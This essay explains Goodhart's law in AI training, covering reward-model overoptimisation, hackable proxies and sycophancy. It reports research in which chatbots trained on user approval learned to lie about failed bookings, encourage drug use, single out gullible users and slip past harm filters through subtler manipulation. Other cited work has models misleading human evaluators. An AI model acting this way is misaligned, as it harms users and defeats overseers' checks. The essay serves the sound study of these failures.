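Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Some replies get a high rating because they are good, and others because the user was in a good mood. If a developer keeps the top-rated 1% of replies as training examples, those replies will be better than average but not as good as their ratings suggest, because the selection also favours good moods. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is mild. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

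Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes replies outside the range in which the link between the measure and the goal was observed. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it explained more. A reward model trained on their choices may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, so the assistant ends up writing 2,000 words that users don't finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this to the risk of extrapolating from data. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the measure can seem to work until the behaviour changes sharply.

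Causal Goodhart comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Users often thank an assistant that has helped them, so a developer who searches old conversations for thanks will find mostly helpful ones. But if the developer trains the assistant to ask for a thank-you, users will thank it more without getting more help. The goodbyes in Meta's live test similarly drew hearts without the improvement that hearts were meant to measure.

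In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. Suppose a developer pays raters a bonus for agreeing with their colleagues. Some will stop reading closely and choose the longer reply because they expect their colleagues to choose it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the money. A sufficiently capable model could also be the adversary if it had other aims and worked out how its developer scored it.

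*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. He wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and noise doesn't cause such a collapse. The second objection is fair, because noise makes a good choice look better than it is, whereas extremal, causal and adversarial effects can make the top-scoring choice a bad one.

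### An example with flattery

A small invented model shows how approval can keep rising while users become worse off. Suppose every reply that an assistant might give has a quality *Q* and an amount of flattery *F*. Both vary across replies along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and neither depends on the other. A negative *F* means coldness. The user's approval *P* and the reply's true value *V* are

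$$P = Q + F \qquad\qquad V = Q - cF^2$$

The constant *c* sets how much harm flattery does. Because *F* is squared, a little flattery does almost no harm and a lot does a great deal. An equal amount of coldness does the same harm, perhaps because the user stops reading.

Now take all the replies with a given approval *P*. Quality and flattery vary equally and count equally towards approval, so on average each supplies half of it, *P*/2. Around that average, *F* still varies with a variance of 1/2. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, so the average of *F*² is 1/2 + *P*²/4. This gives the expected value of a reply with approval *P*:

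$$E[V \mid P] = \frac{P}{2} - c\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{P^2}{4}\right)$$

The gain from quality grows in proportion to approval, *P*, but the harm from flattery grows in proportion to *P*² and eventually exceeds the gain. The slope of expected value is 1/2 − *cP*/2, so expected value peaks at *P* = 1/*c*. With *c* = 0.5, it rises from −0.25 at an approval of 0, where users feel neutral about the reply, to 0.25 at an approval of 2, then falls back to −0.25 at an approval of 4.

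Increasing *N* in best-of-*N* sampling moves a developer along this curve, because the highest approval among the *N* replies tends to rise. The table gives averages for *c* = 0.5.

| Replies drawn (*N*) | Approval of the chosen reply | Value of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | −0.62 |

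Choosing from about ten replies serves the user best. Choosing from 100 is no better than choosing from two, and choosing from 1,000 is worse than sending a reply at random. A developer who measured only approval would see an improvement in every row.

The failure depends on flattery being harmful. If it did no harm (*c* = 0), there would be only regressional Goodhart: expected value would be *P*/2, so each extra point of approval would still add half a point of value on average. The squared term adds extremal Goodhart, because the harm is small for ordinary replies but outweighs the benefit for extreme ones.

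### Measuring the turn

*Q* and *F* aren't known for real replies, so a developer who wanted to plot such a curve would have to pay people for a huge number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a model in place of the people. The researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

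The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They plotted it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, this divergence has an exact formula, log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives 1.4 for ten replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With *a* and *b* as fitted constants that differ between the methods, the gold score *R* followed

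$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here *a* describes the early gain and *b* how fast it erodes. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning (RL), the logarithm grows slowly, so the score peaks later and falls more gradually. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it with up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve afterwards.

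The flattery example produces nearly the same curve. When *N* is large, the highest approval is roughly 2*d*, and substituting that into the expected value gives *d*(1 − *cd*) minus a constant, where *c* corresponds to *b*.

Gao and colleagues varied the set-up to see what moves the turning point.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model | *b* falls steadily, so the gold score peaks higher |
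| More comparisons to train it on | Better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but hardly any benefit below about 2,000 comparisons |
| Larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) | Less to gain, with the peak at almost the same distance |
| KL penalty during RL | The same curve, but training stops earlier on it |

A better reward model also helps in the flattery example. If flattery had half the weight in approval, so that *P* = *Q* + *F*/2, the peak value would rise from 0.25 to 1.6. The peak would also come at 4.5 standard deviations above average approval instead of 1.4, a level a developer would reach only by choosing from hundreds of thousands of replies.

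Developers add the KL penalty to guard against reward hacking, but in this experiment it gave no better result than stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates, but does not test, the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. If the same distance *d* is split into *k* equal rounds and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by *bd* log *k*. This fits the experience of Meta's character team, whose old reward models had become nearly useless on new conversations.

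The experiment has a large gap, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model stands in for people's choices, so the curves measure how far a small reward model departs from those choices, but not how far the choices depart from what is good for people. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that copied the gold one perfectly would show no overoptimisation and would still reward flattery.

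Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits direct alignment algorithms, which learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, and correcting for the length of replies did not solve the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the law. Their version explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. It is the most complete account so far, although its gold standard is still a model.

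### Objectives that leave something out

Gao's curves are measurements and could look different in another system. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead proves that, under certain conditions, optimising a fixed objective will eventually do harm if the objective omits anything people value.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

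Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 7 each, for a total of 16, and no score can fall below zero. As the system shifts towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four scores at 5. But the system's reward keeps rising past that point, and is highest when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and diversity and wellbeing fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, which leaves users worse off than at the start.

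The general theorem has several assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, and a limit on resources forces trade-offs between them.
- The objective counts only some of the attributes and never changes.
- The system pushes the objective as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.
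- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, people's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the system optimises it. The compactness condition holds, for example, when costs and benefits add up across attributes and each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost.

Part of the theorem fits a chat assistant well, because a reply has limited space and reassurance can crowd out a warning about twenty interviews with friends. But an assistant can make some improvements, such as correcting a wrong date, without giving up anything else. Developers also change their objectives, and users leave products that get bad enough. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about continuing to optimise a fixed objective, not as a forecast for any particular assistant.

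### Proxies that nobody could hack

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is safe at any strength. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this exactly. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, such as a trained model's way of replying. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

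where *J* is a policy's average reward. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

A proxy can sometimes leave something out and still be harmless by this definition. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values each equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in what the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

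But a language model chooses its replies with certain probabilities, which makes the definition far harder to satisfy. Suppose the best reply scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both approval and true value, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 on approval and 0.4 on value. A model that gives the best reply 60% of the time and the worst reply otherwise averages 0.6 on both. A model that always flatters scores higher than this on approval but lower on value, so approval is hackable.

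The same construction works for any reply whose two scores differ, however slightly. If the flattering reply had scored 0.41 for approval instead of 0.8, a mixture averaging 0.405 would still reveal the mismatch. When every such mixture is possible, the only unhackable proxies are those that score all policies equally and those that rank them exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result even when only policies with near-maximum proxy scores are allowed.

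When a developer chooses from a fixed list, however, such as twenty finished models, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this result with a slightly stricter condition. The proof is of limited practical help because it starts from the true reward and changes it until two policies tie, and a developer who knew the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

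Under this definition, one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near it. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) offer a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

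In the flattery example, choosing from 1,000 replies counts as hacking by this standard, but choosing from 100 doesn't, even though it loses more than a third of the gain available from choosing from ten. The looser definition misses some losses, but developers have a chance of preventing the hacking it does cover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that its repaired reward functions aren't hackable in this sense.

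### Errors too large for a KL penalty

The KL penalty lowers a model's reward the further it departs from its starting behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

The effect of optimising a measure depends on how quickly its errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values are so rare that they hardly ever matter.

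Suppose a model gives ordinary replies except once in every 1,000, when it produces a strange text that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. This raises the average reward by one point without making the replies any better. The resulting KL divergence from the original model depends on how likely such a text was before optimisation. Raising its probability from *q* to *p* adds about *p* log(*p*/*q*) to the divergence.

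If the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is heavy-tailed, an error above 1,000 points has a starting probability of one in a billion, and the penalty is about 0.01. If the chance is *e*^(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the starting probability is *e*^(−1000) and the penalty is about 1. The gap widens with more extreme errors. If one reply in a million has an error of a million points, the average reward still rises by one point, but the penalty falls to about 0.00003 in the heavy-tailed case and stays at about 1 in the light-tailed case. With heavy tails, a model's reward can therefore rise without limit for almost no penalty, while its users gain nothing.

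*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related result without a KL penalty. When the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, optimisation has only a weak Goodhart effect. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, then among the top scores, a higher proxy score tends to go with a lower target value.

Current reward models don't seem to have this flaw. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found scored only about two points more than a normal reply. Using it 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and future reward models may differ. A reward with an upper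 limit, such as the predicted chance of a heart, also prevents this failure. Bradley–Terry scores have no such limit.

Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation under a weakening KL penalty improves the true value without limit if errors are both light-tailed and independent of that value. Gao's gold scores still fell, probably because the errors weren't independent. The flattery example fails for the same reason. Approval exceeds value by *F* + *cF*², and flattery also lowers value directly, so the replies that approval overrates most tend to be harmful. Flattering replies like these are a more realistic danger than strange texts with absurdly high scores.

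### Where the turning point lies

It can still make sense to optimise an imperfect proxy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT against one, and labellers much preferred the results. In Gao's experiments, gold scores rose before they fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system which doesn't waste resources will at first make people better off if its objective includes the attributes they currently care about most. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. Some harm has reached users since, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update, but developers have no perfect measure to train on instead.

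It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the theorems describe only what happens in the limit or what could happen in some cases, and the constants in Gao's formulas come from an experiment in which the truth was easy to look up. Ordinary validation may not help much either. In the flattery example with *c* = 0.5, approval and value have a correlation of 0.58 across ordinary replies, and choosing from more than about ten replies makes the result worse. With *c* = 0.1, the correlation is only a little higher, at 0.70, but a developer could choose from about a trillion replies before the result started to get worse. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to measure the value of replies that have already been heavily selected for approval, because those are where approval and value differ.

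## What models learn when approval is the reward

In the flattery example, an assistant could raise approval only by giving better replies or more flattering ones. A real language model can also lie, leave out bad news or talk people into things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users to see which of these behaviours the training would reinforce.

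### Training on simulated users

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful reply could please the user.

| Setting | What the user brings | What pleases the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encouragement |
| Booking | A request for a table, ticket or room when the booking tool is broken | A reply that doesn't mention the error |
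| Advice | Doubts about a risky choice, such as skipping medication | Having made the risky choice, which the user then enjoys |
| Politics | A question worded to reveal the user's views | Agreement |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot gave one or two replies in each conversation, and a second language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. In most runs, each round produced 160 conversations per setting, and the researchers treated the ten highest-rated as if they had received a thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as if they had received a thumbs-down.

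They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Unlike the Bradley–Terry approach, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that real users leave. The updated chatbot talked to the simulated users again, and they repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

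The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This was not guaranteed, because KTO can reinforce only replies that the chatbot produces, and it might never have produced harmful ones. Training probably made the replies harmful in small steps, since a slightly weaker warning already gets a slightly better rating.

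By the end of training, the chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose to take some heroin before a critic's visit. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of immunosuppressants wouldn't make much difference. When the booking tool failed, it said it had reserved the table, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. Sometimes it more subtly questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The researchers also trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful strategies emerged in a variety of starting models.

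### Learning whom to manipulate

Few people would approve of a chatbot recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. One group, the gameable users, rewarded the chatbot for endorsing harmful plans, and the other rewarded sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

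Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In one example, it responded to two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, identical except for his character traits. It offered to help the independent version find the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version to shout more often.

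An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose a harmful reply gains four rating points with a gameable user and loses four with anyone else. If the chatbot gave such replies to everyone, its average rating would fall by 3.84 points. If it gave them only to the gameable 2%, its average would rise by 0.08 points. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can therefore earn the highest rating.

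To target gameable users, the model needs a strong clue about who they are. Other users outnumber them 49 to 1, so with these numbers a harmful reply increases the expected reward only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A profile that describes someone as gullible can easily be a strong enough clue.

The researchers also tried other clues, in a population where half the users were gameable. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. When the opening messages differed only subtly, or not at all, it had to rely on what users said next, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. But when the groups are equal in size, even a weak clue is enough for a harmful reply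 to get more reward on average. These follow-ups therefore don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority without an informative profile, which assistants that remember earlier conversations may have.

Such targeting is hard to notice. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Overall approval would hardly change either, judging by the 0.08 points. Targeting is less of a problem with paid raters because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

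### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, which used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

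In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop claiming false bookings, which the filter caught, and to discourage users from booking at all. When one user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. This is arguably worse than lying about the booking, because the user would probably discover a false booking at the door but might never learn why the chatbot had discouraged them from going.

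The filter missed much of the subtle manipulation in the booking and advice conversations. In the therapy and politics conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. When mild encouragement passes the filter, encouragement is still rewarded, and training can make the chatbot's encouragement more extreme than any example it was trained on.

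Standard tests mostly did not reveal the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, on which a higher score is worse.

| Version of the chatbot | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
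| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that lied about bookings scored exactly as it had before training. The version trained with safety examples scored better than the original chatbot on all three tests, yet it still encouraged harmful behaviour. Adding those examples was therefore worse than adding none for a developer who relied on the tests, because the scores improved much more than the behaviour did.

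A language model acting as judge could recognise the crude behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has. It missed subtler cases. Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also inconclusive. When the researchers gave the chatbot a private space to think before replying, some of its reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most justified whatever training had rewarded.

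### What simulated users can't show

These experiments show what models can learn when harmful replies earn approval, but not how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some conditions were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting consistently led to better ratings, whereas a real transplant patient might become ill and stop using the chatbot.

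Ratings were also far more plentiful than in a real product. Every simulated conversation received one, whereas about one Meta AI reply in 1,000 gets a heart. At that rate, a million replies would yield about 1,000 hearts, only about 20 of them from a 2% minority. A product with enough traffic could still collect plenty, but the model might take much longer to learn the targeting, or might never learn it.

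The researchers' main defence is that a small minority of gameable users is enough, and that it would be surprising if no such minority existed. This is reasonable, especially for false bookings, because any user who can't see the error might approve. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. Those cases may have had other causes, and nobody can isolate the effect of the training using only screenshots.

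A trial with real people would be expensive, and hard to justify ethically for conversations about drugs or medication. Training over longer conversations might produce subtler manipulation, but training runs with conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to show it.

### Persuading people who are trying to check

An earlier experiment used real people to evaluate the results, though not to train the models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

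For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

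Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an answer or program came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
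|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers became barely more accurate. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading experiment, this rate rose from 41% before RLHF to 65% afterwards, so people would then have judged these answers more accurately by flipping a coin.

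The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the earlier program, yet only the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument.

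#### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this to faults in the experiment. Carroll also co-led the simulated-user study, so he isn't generally sceptical of the danger. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, nearly nine in ten questions couldn't be answered from it. Since the model usually lacked the information to answer and the reward model couldn't check the answer, there was little to reward except persuasive writing.

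The critics reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They showed both models the whole passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70%, alongside the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original it had fallen. The original result therefore seems to depend partly on the older model or its instructions. The critics reran only this version and had no people judge the answers. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't test how much that mattered.

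The original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a hurried person can't check a long text either. That is a fair reason to limit what the judge sees, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should see so little of the passage, since people who ask an assistant about a document normally provide it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. The student with the weak sample is such a judge, since her plan to interview her friends shows that she can't tell good advice about sampling from bad.

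### When optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Raters can also reward errors they could detect, simply because the errors are agreeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. A reply that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be chosen, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

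A preference for agreement among raters doesn't by itself mean that training will make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it will. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. With the KL penalty described earlier, ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of agreeing replies becomes

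$$p' = \frac{p\,m_{\text{agree}}}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where *m*_agree is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and *m*_correct is the same average over the replies that correct the user. Sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when *m*_agree is greater than *m*_correct.

Suppose the model agrees with the user 30% of the time before training, and replies score 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Training raises agreement to 54% with β at 1, and to 76% with a weaker penalty, β at 0.5. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 raises that to just under 3%, so a model that is already very likely to correct the user has some protection.

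When the penalty is strong and training changes little, the condition reduces to comparing ordinary averages, so sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, rare high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose correcting replies all score 1, and agreeing replies score 0 except for one in ten, which scores 4. Correcting replies have the higher average, and under a strong penalty (β = 10) agreement falls from 30% to 29%. Under a weak penalty (β = 1), agreement rises to 50%. A developer who tested this reward only under a strong penalty would therefore miss the rise and think the reward safe.

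#### From raters' choices to the reward

The reward gap comes from people's choices between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that if these choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are above zero.

A reward model can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often, because a few firm rejections of agreement can outweigh a mild preference for it elsewhere. Suppose raters compare agreeing replies with correcting ones. They choose agreement 60% of the time in nine of every ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of choices overall, but its average log-odds is about −0.1 because the formula gives great weight to near-unanimous choices, so the reward model favours correction.

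To see how common the gap is, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, drawing more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on those prompts and less likely to on the others. The reward model's net effect on sycophancy therefore depends on which questions users ask and how large the gaps are.

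Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement with false beliefs at its starting level. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the first example above, the penalty is one point. This fix is so far only theoretical, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build. A reply can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

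### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before training on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The developers had trained each model first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on preferences between replies.

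The researchers gave every version three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. In the Perez test, users describe themselves and their opinions, and the score is how often the model sides with them on a two-option question. The third test, *ELEPHANT*, measures social sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Change |
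|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

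In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four. The average change across all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. By contrast, scores on *ELEPHANT* rose by 27 to 35 points between the original text-predicting models and their SFT versions.

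The 92% figure slightly understates how much preference training contributed, because it measures from a score of zero, which isn't always the natural baseline. On the Perez test, a model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42 points above it after preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the excess. The same scores mean that preference training nearly halved the share of cases in which the model disagreed with the user, from 15.2% to 8%.

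Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly examples from each training stage produced it. SFT examples produced it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The datasets that produced it most strongly were SFT datasets, especially those built around invented characters. Those examples are an obvious place to look for a cause, though this result doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour.

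After preference training, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning that used automatically checked answers instead of human approval. Its score on the Perez test rose by another 11.7 points during this stage, so removing human ratings from training evidently doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

### How far the findings conflict

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain what happens to agreement that a model already shows. Their condition allows it to fall as well as rise, and Yang and colleagues found both. In all three model families, Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies in the preference data produced more of the sycophantic pattern than the rejected ones, the kind of bias Shapira and colleagues describe. The bias was apparently too weak, or too often outweighed by other qualities of the replies, to raise the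 scores consistently.

The results contradict the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data are more to blame than users' preferences. That seems right for these three models, but preferences may still have influenced them indirectly. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the SFT examples, and a small model that imitates their replies could acquire a bias that originated with human raters. The researchers can't trace this because the larger models' training data is secret.

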